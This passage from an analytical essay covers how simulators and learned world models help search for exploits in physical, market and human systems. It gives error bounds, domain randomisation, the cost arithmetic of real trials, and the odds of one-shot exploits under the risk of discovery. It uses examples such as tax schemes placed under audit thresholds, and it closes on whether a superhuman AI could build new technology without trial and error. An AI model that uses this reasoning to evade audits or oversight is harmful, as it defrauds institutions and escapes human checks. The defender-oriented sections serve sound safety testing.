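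**Sensitivity.** The per-step error $\delta$ is a poor measure for physical systems because it ignores how far off a prediction is. If a ball always lands in one exact spot and the simulator predicts a spot one millimetre away, $\delta$ is 1, the same as if the prediction were a metre off. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use distance instead. If each prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, the error after $n$ steps of a fixed plan is at most

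$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}),$$

where $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states. They calculate $K$ for both the real system and the simulator, and use the smaller of the two. With errors of 1 mm per step, the limit after 50 steps is about 10 mm if $K$ is 0.9, 50 mm if $K$ is 1, and 1.2 metres if $K$ is 1.1.

$K$ is low for a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, since it ends up in the same place wherever it starts, and high for a marble balanced on a ridge. Contact and timing can make $K$ extremely large for a moment, because a millimetre or a few thousandths of a second can determine whether a gripper catches an object or knocks it over. An exploit that depends on such a moment needs a simulator that is very accurate at that point, even if the rest of the plan is simple.

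*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how designers can limit the growth of errors by forcing a model to have a low $K$. Such a model is less suitable for exploit search because its predictions change only gradually, so it can't reproduce an abrupt threshold in the real system.

Systems of rules often show the opposite pattern: small errors have no effect until they cross a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' grid, errors of less than about half a square made almost no difference, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Larger errors made success collapse. If inspectors investigate every return with deductions above $10,000, a simulator that puts the threshold at $10,500 will correctly approve a scheme that claims $6,000. But it will also approve one that claims $10,200, which the real inspectors will investigate.

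## Making simulated solutions hold in reality

Most simulators are far too inaccurate to guarantee that a plan will work in reality. Robotics researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s and have found several ways to make more simulated solutions transfer. They can favour plans that tolerate the simulator's errors, use real data to correct the errors, or keep the search away from situations where errors are likely. Some of these methods work by discarding unusual plans. This suits robots, which usually have to do something ordinary reliably, but exploits are usually out of the ordinary, so these methods may discard them too.

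### Varying the simulator at random

Domain randomisation changes the simulator a little for every trial, so that a plan scores well only if it works in many different versions. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ are random draws of the uncertain settings, such as friction or sensor delay, the search looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat J_{\theta_i}(\pi),$$

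where $\hat J_{\theta_i}(\pi)$ is the policy's score in the simulator with settings $\theta_i$. A policy that relies on one exact value of the friction does well in only a few of these simulators, and it loses to a policy that copes with all of them.

In 1995, Nick Jakobi and two colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of random noise. The controllers transferred best when the simulated noise was about as large as the noise on the real robot. With too little noise, the controllers relied on regularities that the real sensors didn't have, and with too much, they used strategies that needed the noise.

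Jakobi then proposed deliberately crude simulators. The programmer models only the features the task needs, and varies them slightly so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors. Everything else varies so much from trial to trial that no controller can depend on it. Controllers evolved this way worked on several real robots, including an eight-legged walker.

OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale in 2018. Its robot hand had to turn a block to a requested position, then to another, until it dropped the block or reached 50 in a row. The simulator varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the hand's motors and many other settings. With this variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three years without it. On the real hand, the policy trained with variation reached a median of 13 positions in a row, versus zero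 for the one trained without it. In simulation the first policy usually reached 50, so much of its skill didn't transfer.

A year later, the same hand solved a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary solving program chose the turns, and the policy carried them out. The training software widened the range of variation whenever the policy could handle the current range, and the policy trained for about 13,000 simulated years. The real hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

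OpenAI could do this because it used a physics engine, in which a program can change the value of each named setting. A world model has no separate number for friction. Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature in their Doom experiment, but this is only a rough substitute because it makes every prediction less certain instead of varying the features that someone has reason to doubt.

### A printed turtle

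The same averaging can make an exploit found in a simulator work in the physical world. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses a known flaw in image classifiers, neural networks that identify the object in a picture. A small, carefully chosen change to the picture can make a classifier misidentify the object. Earlier studies had found that these changes often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes, which suggested that the flaw might not matter much outside a computer.

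Athalye and his colleagues searched for surface patterns that fooled an image classifier on average over many simulated views. The simulation randomly varied the angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and the errors of a colour 3D printer. The team then printed two objects and photographed each one 100 times from many viewpoints.

| Printed object | Wrong name the researchers chose | Classifier gave that name | Another wrong name | Correct name |
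|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier named unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

These results cover only two objects, and the researchers chose the viewpoints by walking around them. Still, the results show that an exploit found in a rough simulation can work after printing, under real lighting and through a real camera. This case was fairly easy because the researchers had an exact copy of the classifier. They had to approximate only the physical steps between the object and the classifier, which are easy to list.

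Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern robust to a wider range of conditions generally requires it to differ more from the original surface. If the range is wide enough, no pattern works. The method also doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work in conditions outside the chosen range.

### What random variation discards

Random variation removes fragile plans, which are not necessarily the false ones. Suppose a simulator draws a system's response delay at random for each run. A sturdy plan gains $20 at any delay. A false loophole gains $100, but only at delays the real system never has. If those delays make up 5% of the range, the loophole gains $5 on average, and the search correctly selects the sturdy plan.

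Now suppose a real exploit also gains $100, but only within a band of delays that covers 5% of the range and includes the true delay. This exploit also averages $5, so the search discards it too. A search that averaged over many chips and temperatures would also have rejected Thompson's tone-detecting circuit.

Better measurement can make such an exploit viable. If measuring the delay narrows its range to a tenth of the original width, and the new range includes the whole band of delays at which the exploit works, the real exploit works in half the runs and averages $50. The searcher has to pay for the measurement, which may require contact with the real system.

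Variation also covers only the properties that somebody has listed to vary. Varying the aircraft's weight and speed in Feldt's landing simulator would probably not have removed the false loophole, because every version would have had the same overflow bug. Variation cannot add a missing mechanism either, such as the price response that Mizuta's fixed price record lacked.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

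Engineers can measure how the simulator differs from reality and correct it, instead of preparing a policy for every possible value of a setting. The best-known success is Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023. Swift flies through a course of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. The team trained its first policy by trial and error in a hand-built simulator.

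The team then flew that policy on the real course while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. Comparing the recordings with the simulator's predictions revealed two kinds of error. The real drone experienced forces that the simulator had left out or got wrong, and its own estimate of its position drifted in ways the simulator hadn't reproduced. The team fitted a statistical model to each error, added both models to the simulator, and trained the policy further in it. Swift won 15 of 25 head-to-head races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

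Such a correction requires far less data than learning a whole simulator, because the hand-written physics is already nearly right. But it is reliable only for manoeuvres similar to those in the flights the team recorded. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift was not trained to recover from a crash and could fail if the lighting changed. The method also needs an independent record of each flight, which the motion-capture system provided.

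Researchers can correct learned simulators in a similar way. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a video world model called Prophet on recordings from many kinds of robot, then adapted it to new robots, objects and scenes with a small amount of new data. They used it to train several robot policies by trial and error, and report 24–30% gains in success on real robots. The model learns from the general recordings how objects usually move when a robot pushes or lifts them, so the new data only have to cover details specific to the new setting, including any that an exploit depends on.

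### Keeping the search where the model is reliable

When nobody can correct a world model everywhere, the search can avoid the places where it is probably wrong. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. To calculate $u$, MOPO trains several networks on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation as $u$.

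If the penalty is at least as large as the model's error in every state that the policy visits in the simulator, the policy's real value can't be lower than its penalised value. This is because the gap between the policy's simulated and real value is a sum of the model's errors over those states, so subtracting the penalty removes at least the whole gap.

For example, suppose one scheme appears to save $50,000 with a total penalty of $45,000, and another appears to save $12,000 with a total penalty of $2,000. The guaranteed savings are $5,000 and $10,000, so the search picks the second scheme. That choice is sensible for someone who can't risk a failure, but if the first scheme would in fact save $50,000, the search has rejected a valuable exploit only because it was unfamiliar.

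MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues also published in 2020, uses the disagreement between networks directly. If any two networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the simulated run stops with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where the networks agree.

Both methods depend on recognising the errors. MOPO's guarantee fails if $u$ is too small. In Singh's audit of the walking-robot simulator, the networks' disagreement was too small. A penalty can reduce the number of false loopholes, but it can't remove one that every network predicts with confidence.

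#### Short rollouts

Errors also matter less if each simulated run is short. MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts its rollouts from states the agent has visited in the target environment and runs each for between one step and a few dozen. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, a 200-step rollout has an 87% chance of containing at least one, while a 10-step rollout has about a 10% chance. Many short rollouts, started at different points along recorded runs, can still cover a long task. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the target environment as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

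In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended this to a four-stage task in which a robot had to package a phone. Each simulated run started from a recorded state at the beginning of a stage, and the policy received a reward for completing that stage, so the model never had to predict the whole task in one run. The success rate on the real robot rose from 30% to 75%.

They also found that jerky exploration makes a video model's predictions worse. Trial-and-error learning normally adds random changes to the robot's movements, but they kept these changes consistent across each short burst of movement. This lets the policy try different movements without the jitter that the model predicts badly, though it also rules out any exploit that needs jitter.

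Short rollouts are harder to use for an exploit that nobody has tried, because they require recorded states from partway through it and a searcher who knows which intermediate results to reward. The stages of phone packaging are obvious, but the third step of an undiscovered tax scheme may look like a pointless loss until the fifth step makes it profitable.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WMPO*, reject short rollouts partly because, they argue, accurate rewards are hard to define for a short stretch of video and a policy may learn to exploit inaccurate ones. Their world model instead generates each attempt from start to finish, and a separate network judges whether the robot succeeded. This gives the search a clearer goal, but leaves more time for errors to build up.

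### Refitting the model to the improving policy

Refitting the world model, the last step of the standard model-based loop, matters more as the policy improves, because the policy starts to do things that weren't in the model's training data.

Most robot recordings lack failures, so WMPO fine-tunes its world model on real runs of the policy being improved, including the failed ones.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much refitting helps. They trained a video world model to stand in for the target system, a set of simulated household tasks. For each group of ten tasks, they allowed 2,500 runs in the target system. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs by the original policy, and the policy then practised inside the model. Next, they refitted the model once with another 1,000 runs by the improved policy, which then practised again.

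On one group of tasks, the original policy succeeded 61.5% of the time, and the full method raised that to 81.5%. Without refitting, the method's success rate fell to 71.0%. It fell less, to 78.2%, when the method kept refitting but did not start some simulated runs near critical moments, such as recent failures.

Across all four groups, the full method raised average success from 39.9% to 69.2%. Learning by trial and error directly in the target, with the same 2,500 runs, reached 44.6%. A world model can therefore improve success far more with a fixed number of real trials, at least on tasks like these. Success on the longest tasks rose from 13.7% to only 35.8%, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that false predictions remain a problem over very long runs and where contact between objects is delicate.

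They also tested the method on a real robot arm with two tasks. For each task, they trained the original policy on 10 human demonstrations, recorded 150 real runs of that policy to train the world model, and then trained the policy further in that model. They made 30 test attempts per task before and after this further training.

| Task | Before practice in the world model | After |
|---|---|---|
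| Put a banana on a plate | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Put bread on a marker | 23 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Both | 61.7% | 91.7% |

The improvement with the banana is much too large to be chance, but the one with the bread could easily be.

These real-robot results show that a fixed world model can be enough when the improved policy does roughly the same things as the original one, only more reliably. A policy that discovered a strange new strategy would have moved much further from the data the model learned from. The results don't show that refitting works, because the model had learned only from the original policy's runs. In a later version of the paper, the researchers explain that they skipped refitting on real robots for efficiency, and instead recorded the policy at several points in its early training to get more varied behaviour in the data.

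*VLAW* describes an experiment that refit a world model on runs from a real robot. Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and the experimenters attribute an improvement of 11.6 points to training on model-generated runs. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the real runs themselves.

Each refit requires more real runs, some of which will probably fail. That is acceptable when the task involves a banana and a plate. But a failed attempt at a one-shot exploit ends the chance to use it, so refitting can't correct the model's predictions about that exploit in time. Someone could refit the model on safer, similar actions, but the crucial step might remain untested.

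### Predicting where a world model will fail

Refitting would need fewer real runs if researchers knew beforehand which runs would improve the model most. Hansen and Wang (2026) tried to identify those runs in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use *hallucination* for a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what the real system would do, and argue that it happens mainly where the training data are sparse.

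Researchers trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games, and developed three warning signals that don't require knowing the right answer. The first measures how much the model's predictions vary when it repeats the same prediction with different random noise. The second measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into a picture and back again. The third measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is still computing it. On about 9,000 short sequences that the model hadn't seen, each signal's rank correlation with prediction quality had an absolute value of about 0.80.

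The signals can therefore identify many bad predictions before anyone runs a real trial. But no search had selected these test sequences for high scores. A search might find errors that the signals miss, just as it finds errors in the model.

Hansen and Wang then used a warning signal to decide what data to collect. On each of ten new tasks, their program simulated several courses of action, picked the one with the strongest warning, and carried it out for real. They added 50 such runs per task to the training data and compared the result with adding 50 runs from other sources. The planning score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well a program performs the new tasks by planning with the model. Prediction quality is measured relative to repeating the last picture, and is negative when the model's predictions are worse than that.

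| Runs added for each new task | Prediction quality (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with the strongest warnings | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data collected using the warning signal was better than data from random actions and nearly as good as an expert's, and collecting it didn't require knowing how to do the task. Adding runs of random actions made the predictions far more accurate, but the planning score was lower than with no new data. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, the table gives little support for judging a simulator by the accuracy of its pictures.

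"Preventable" is too strong a word for these results. A planning score of 0.325 is far below the maximum, and all the tasks were simulated. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to larger models or to real robots.

Hansen and Wang's program uses the warning signal to seek out uncertain actions, whereas MOPO uses it to avoid them. Avoiding them saves real trials but hides unfamiliar exploits. Seeking them out gives the search a better chance of finding something new, but the program has to perform them on the actual system. If that system is a bank or a tax office, someone may notice a series of strange actions long before the model is accurate.

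## Testing candidates in reality and counting the total cost

A search in a simulator produces candidates that work there. Some are false loopholes, and usually only a real trial can identify them. The total cost of finding an exploit this way therefore includes building the simulator, running the search and testing the candidates.

### The price of one working exploit

Suppose that a share $p$ of all candidates would work in reality and that a real trial costs $C$, including staff time and any damage. Someone who picks candidates at random and tries each one on the real system needs $1/p$ trials on average, so one working exploit costs

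$$\frac{C}{p}.$$

With a simulator, the searcher runs every candidate there first and makes real trials only of those that pass. The *detection rate* $s$ is the share of working exploits that pass, and the *false-positive rate* $f$ is the share of useless candidates that pass anyway. A random candidate has a chance $ps$ of working and passing, and a chance $(1-p)f$ of passing although it is useless. The *precision* $q$, which is the share of passing candidates that also work in reality, is therefore

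$$q=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

On average, the searcher must simulate $1/(ps)$ candidates to get one that both works and passes, and must then make $1/q$ real trials to find it. If the simulator costs $B$ to build and $c$ per run, the expected total is

$$B+\frac{c}{ps}+\frac{C}{q}.$$

For example, suppose one candidate in a million works, a real trial costs $1,000, a simulated one costs 1 cent, and half of the working exploits pass in the simulator. Searching in reality takes a million trials and costs $1 billion. Searching in the simulator takes two million runs, which contain two working exploits on average, one of which passes. If the false-positive rate is one in 10,000, about 200 useless candidates also pass, so the precision is about 0.5%.

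| Method | Simulated runs | Real tests | Cost, not counting the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in reality | None | 1,000,000 | $1 billion |
| Simulator with $f$ = 1 in 10,000 | 2 million ($20,000) | About 200 ($200,000) | About $220,000 |
| Simulator with $f$ = 1 in a million | 2 million ($20,000) | About 3 ($3,000) | About $23,000 |

Even the worse simulator is worth building at almost any price below $1 billion. Making it a hundred times more selective saves only about another $198,000, so a searcher who can afford 200 failures has little reason to pay for a very accurate simulator.

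The $1 billion figure assumes blind guessing. A search that builds on its best attempts, as the one in Q\*bert did, could need far fewer trials. The formula also assumes that the real system doesn't change during the search, but some systems react to being tested.

Nobody knows these rates beforehand, but $f$ is fairly easy to estimate. When working exploits are very rare, nearly all random candidates don't work, so the share that passes the simulator is almost exactly $f$. Precision can't exceed $p$ divided by this pass rate. If one random candidate in 10,000 passes, and an assessor believes at most one in a million works, then at most 1% of the passing candidates are real exploits.

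The detection rate $s$ is harder to estimate because this requires exploits already known to work, such as old tax schemes. It is also an average over different kinds of exploit, and it is zero for those that depend on a mechanism the simulator lacks.

### How optimisation changes the list

The example used random candidates. A search that improves its candidates in rounds also moves towards the simulator's errors, so strong optimisation raises $f$. If the simulator is any good, it raises $p$ as well. When working exploits are rare, the number of real tests per exploit is roughly

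$$1+\frac{f}{ps},$$

so it grows if $f$ rises faster than $p$.

Suppose that optimisation makes candidates ten times as likely to work, but makes useless ones a hundred times as likely to pass. With the worse simulator, the searcher then needs only 200,000 simulated runs, which cost $2,000, but about 2,000 real tests, which cost $2 million. The stronger search makes the whole project about nine times as expensive. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model is an extreme case. At its lowest temperature, nearly every policy survived to the end, so $f$ was close to 1 and passing was almost no evidence that a policy would work.

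Optimised candidates also tend to resemble each other. If 200 of them rely on the same simulator error, one real trial may be enough to reject them all, provided the searcher works out why it failed. Otherwise, the searcher could use up the whole budget testing candidates that fail for the same reason.

### Exploits that allow only one attempt

A *one-shot exploit* must work on the first real attempt, because failure rules out another. The searcher can't work through a list of candidates, so the chance of success equals the simulator's precision, which is 0.5% for one simulator in the example and 33% for the other. At 33%, an attempt is worthwhile on average if the gain from success is more than twice the loss from failure. At 0.5%, the gain would have to be about 200 times the loss.

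Many real situations lie between unlimited attempts and a single one. A bank may overlook a strange transaction, or it may investigate and close the loophole. If each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of ending the search, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,d}.$$

| Chance that a failure ends the search | No simulator | $f$ = 1 in 10,000 | $f$ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
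| 1% | 0.01% | 33% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 100% (one-shot) | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 33% |

The risk of discovery protects a system much better than the cost of trials does. At $1,000 per trial, the search is affordable with either simulator. But if one failed trial in ten leads to discovery, a search using the worse simulator fails about 95% of the time.

When simulated runs are cheap, the searcher can sometimes raise precision by setting a stricter test, such as accepting only candidates that score far above the rest. Suppose this cuts the detection rate from 50% to 5% and the false-positive rate from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. The search then needs 20 million simulated runs, which cost $200,000, and precision rises from 0.5% to 33%. This works only if real exploits are more likely than false ones to pass the stricter test, which may not hold if the highest scores come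 from the simulator's errors.

A mathematical guarantee would remove the gamble, but the safe-horizon results provide one only for short plans or extremely accurate simulators.

### How often simulated failures turn out to be real

Safety testers have measured precision directly, because they also search in simulators for rare events and then check them in reality. They look for failures of a robot or a self-driving car instead of exploits, but the arithmetic is the same.

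In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a self-driving Lincoln in a scenario where it turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates and walks on. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California from hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans and photographs. In the simulator, they varied the pedestrian's starting time, distance walked before stopping and length of hesitation. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

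The team then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times in total on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. Two of the cases had been unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 real runs were unsafe (62.5%), including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 real runs were safe (93.3%). The remaining run was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85.

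Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run. At a precision of 62.5%, finding one unsafe run takes about four person-hours.

But eight runs are too few to estimate the precision reliably. Even if all eight had been independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and the estimate is less certain than that because the runs came from only two cases.

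Despite the 93.3%, the simulator could also miss most unsafe cases, because it labels most cases safe. Out of 1,000 random cases, it would flag about 20, of which 12 or 13 would be unsafe on the track. If 6.7% of the other 980 were also unsafe, the simulator would miss about 65 unsafe cases and detect only about 16% of the total. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the team deliberately picked three of the five safe cases for being close to dangerous ones, and the near miss came from one of these. None of the five runs of the clearly safe cases went wrong.

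A precision of 62.5% would not carry over to rare exploits either. The simulator's precision was high on the test track largely because unsafe behaviour was common there. The same rough figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. If only one candidate in a million worked, a simulator with these rates would require about 50,000 real tests to find each working exploit.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found much worse agreement between simulated and real runs for a small model car on an indoor track. In one layout with two obstacles, a neural network that steered directly from camera images failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. A second driving system, with separate software for detecting obstacles and planning a route, passed all eight simulated runs but failed four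 of the eight real ones. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track. The failures came from obstacle detection, and they didn't appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data was unrealistically clean.

Learned world models have found real failures too. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind added hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, ran the robot's policy inside a video model, and then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with real objects. *RedVLA* (2026) describes real robots that grabbed a knife lying on their target or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials. These results show that such failures occur in reality, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to estimate precision.

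A simulator can predict overall success rates correctly and still be wrong about which attempts fail, and an exploit search depends on individual attempts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the success rates a world model predicted for six robot policies and their real ones, but this doesn't show whether the model correctly predicted which attempts would fail.

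### Finding more failures with the same number of tests

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a world model improves the list of candidates. The system looks for starting conditions, such as a parking layout or the shape of a road, in which a trained agent fails. It learns from the agent's training log, which records the agent's observations, its actions and how each episode ended. Given a new starting condition, the world model generates several episodes, including the agent's actions, and estimates the chance of failure. A search uses these estimates to pick 50 conditions, and the researchers run each once in an ordinary simulator.

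The table gives the average number of new failures among the 50 runs. DreamTest and the rival methods each combined the predictions of ten models, and the table shows the results for each with its best search method.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival predictor | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Keeping a simulated human body upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 at most |
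| Driving by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 | Fewer than 1 |

DreamTest found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best competing method, although the difference on the upright-body task could be due to chance. The competing methods predicted failure directly from the starting condition, without simulating what would happen. DreamTest's gain over random tests was much larger. Between 24% and 43% of the tests DreamTest picked revealed new failures, so finding each one took about two to four runs on average.

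Simulating the episode step by step in the learned model helped most where failure depended on a long series of events. When Xu and colleagues instead predicted failure from only the same model's summary of the starting condition, a standard measure of how well the predictions rank failures fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on the driving task. The measure barely changed on the upright-body task, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the body falls.

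The world model also took little time to train and run. Training one copy took between 20 minutes and an hour, and ten copies together could score a starting condition in about a hundredth of a second. The predicted episodes drifted away from the real ones, and a predicted car sometimes kept driving after the real one had crashed. The estimates still ranked the candidates well enough to be useful.

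On the driving task, precision was misleading for one search method, which started from known failures and altered them a little at a time. About 37 of its 50 picks failed, a precision of 74%, but 33 of them exactly repeated failures from the training log. Fewer than four were new, and even that figure is generous, because a condition counted as new if any of its numbers differed at the fourth decimal place.

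Xu and colleagues checked every result in a simulator, so their figures measure how well a simulator that takes little compute predicts one that takes more. Moving from the second simulator to a physical car or robot would add further errors.

### Tests between the simulator and reality

Using a cheap simulator to choose which candidates to run in a better one can also reduce the number of real tests. Suppose the roughly 200 candidates from the worked example go through a second simulator that costs $10 per run and passes 90% of working exploits but only 1% of useless candidates. That leaves about three real tests per working exploit and cuts the total from about $220,000 to about $28,000, not counting the cost of building either simulator.

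This assumes the second simulator makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both are world models trained on the same records.

A partly real test is more likely to catch the first simulator's errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove their model car on the real track while software added virtual obstacles to its camera and depth-sensor data. In the layout described above, the camera-based system passed all five of these runs and the other system failed four of eight, as in reality. In an unfamiliar room, the camera-based system failed all three real runs and all three mixed ones, although it had passed all three in pure simulation. Mixed tests still need a car, a track and people's time, but hitting a virtual obstacle causes no damage.

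*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes similar stages for AI agents that use software. Testing would move from a simulator to a separate copy of the real application, and then to limited real use in which a person must approve any action that could have serious consequences.

### A language model in place of the tools

Agents built on language models can send email, move money and delete files, so testing them on real accounts is risky. Building a safe copy of every tool, however, takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate the tools instead. When an agent tried to transfer money, for example, GPT-4 wrote the reply that the bank's software might have given.

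*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu covered 311 tools and that a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment with working tools. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real risks. This precision figure rests on the reviewers' judgement, not on real trials.

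Li and colleagues also report a "false positive rate" of 31.2% for ToolEmu. This is the share of reported failures that were not real, whereas $f$ is the share of harmless cases that a simulator reports as failures. Confusing the two can make a cost estimate badly wrong. If $f$ were 31.2% and one candidate in a million worked, the precision could not exceed about 0.0003%.

ToolEmu takes 15 minutes per case and a real sandbox takes eight hours, but using ToolEmu would cut the time needed to find a real failure by only about three-quarters. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and if 68.8% of those failures were real, about one case in six contained a real one. Finding a real failure would then take about 49 hours using only real sandboxes. Running ToolEmu first and confirming each reported failure in a real sandbox would take about 13 hours, most of it for the confirmation. A simulator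 saves the most time when the searcher is looking for something rare.

The search can also cover conditions in the simulated world. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes a mode of ToolEmu in which the simulator sets up situations where the agent is likely to fail. This should find failures faster, but some of those situations may never occur in practice.

Simple simulators may miss many real failures, and this may be a bigger weakness than false alarms. Li and colleagues find consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic tests than in less realistic tests of similar risks. This is only weak evidence, because the tests also differ in other ways.

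### The same arithmetic for defenders

A bank, a tax authority or a car maker can run the same search to close the loopholes it finds. Real trials usually cost a defender less, because the defender has permission and can often use an exact copy. If a trial costs $10 instead of $1,000, the 200 real trials in the example cost $2,000. A defender can sometimes skip real trials altogether. For example, a legislator who finds a suspicious gap in a bill can reword it without proving that anyone could have used it.

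Developers often have better data as well. DreamTest needed a detailed log of the agent's training, which an outsider would rarely have.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *false alarms*, simulated failures that don't recur in reality, from *false confidence*, which arises when a simulator is too forgiving and hides real failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that false alarms may be tolerable when testing self-driving cars, while missed hazards are catastrophic. A defender should therefore accept a higher $f$ in return for a higher $s$, whereas someone planning a one-shot exploit would make the opposite choice.

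Detecting every loophole is hard, though. If a system has ten loopholes and the simulator has an independent 90% chance of revealing each, it will reveal all ten only 35% of the time, and an attacker needs just one. But an attacker with the same simulator can use it to find only loopholes the defender could also have found. If the defender searches first, at least as thoroughly, and closes every loophole found, the simulator is of no further use to the attacker. Finding the remaining loopholes would take real trials, a different simulator or an understanding of the system.

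Simulators help less with proving that a system is safe. One confirmed failure is enough to reveal a flaw, but an estimate of how often a system fails has to correct for the simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, make this correction by running some situations both in reality and in simulation. In simplified form, their estimate of a robot's real success rate is

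$$\text{average simulated score}+\text{average of (real score}-\text{simulated score)},$$

where the second average uses only the situations they tested both ways. Simulated runs are cheap enough to make the first average very precise, but the second depends on the number of real tests. The method saved only 20–25% of the real trials.

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of the same problem. A tester records 17 near misses in 500 drives on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated drives (2.25%). The tester wants to be 95% confident that the real and simulated rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated drives raises this to 91%, and the simulator passes only after the tester improves it. For much rarer failures, 500 real drives would probably contain none, and the tester would have almost no way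 to tell whether the simulator's rate was right.

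## Judging physical, market and human systems

Nobody can run an exact copy of a new material, a market or a tax inspector on another computer, so anyone who searches such a system for exploits needs a hand-built simulator or a world model. Its quality depends on what people know about the target. Davis and Marcus (2016), in *The scope and limits of simulation in automated reasoning*, argue that simulation works best when the task is prediction, the information is complete, a reasonably good theory exists, and the range of sizes and times is not extreme. Otherwise, they consider simulation less effective or entirely inappropriate.

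Physicists have an excellent theory of matter, but they rarely know the exact state of a real object, and a whole machine's behaviour may depend on what its electrons do. Markets produce detailed records, but traders change their behaviour when they learn something new. For a single official, there is usually neither a good theory of how they will behave nor good information about them.

Davis and Marcus also survey ways to reason about physical things without simulating them. People can tell that a sealed bottle won't spill in a bag, without calculating how the water moves. So an AI that can't simulate something accurately may still be able to predict the part it needs.

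### Does new technology need trial and error?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a scenario in which a superhuman AI designs a radically new technology on a computer, gets people to build it, and succeeds without a long series of failed attempts. Sokolsky (2022) replied in *Contra EY* that inventors need trial and error, and that greater intelligence would not change this.

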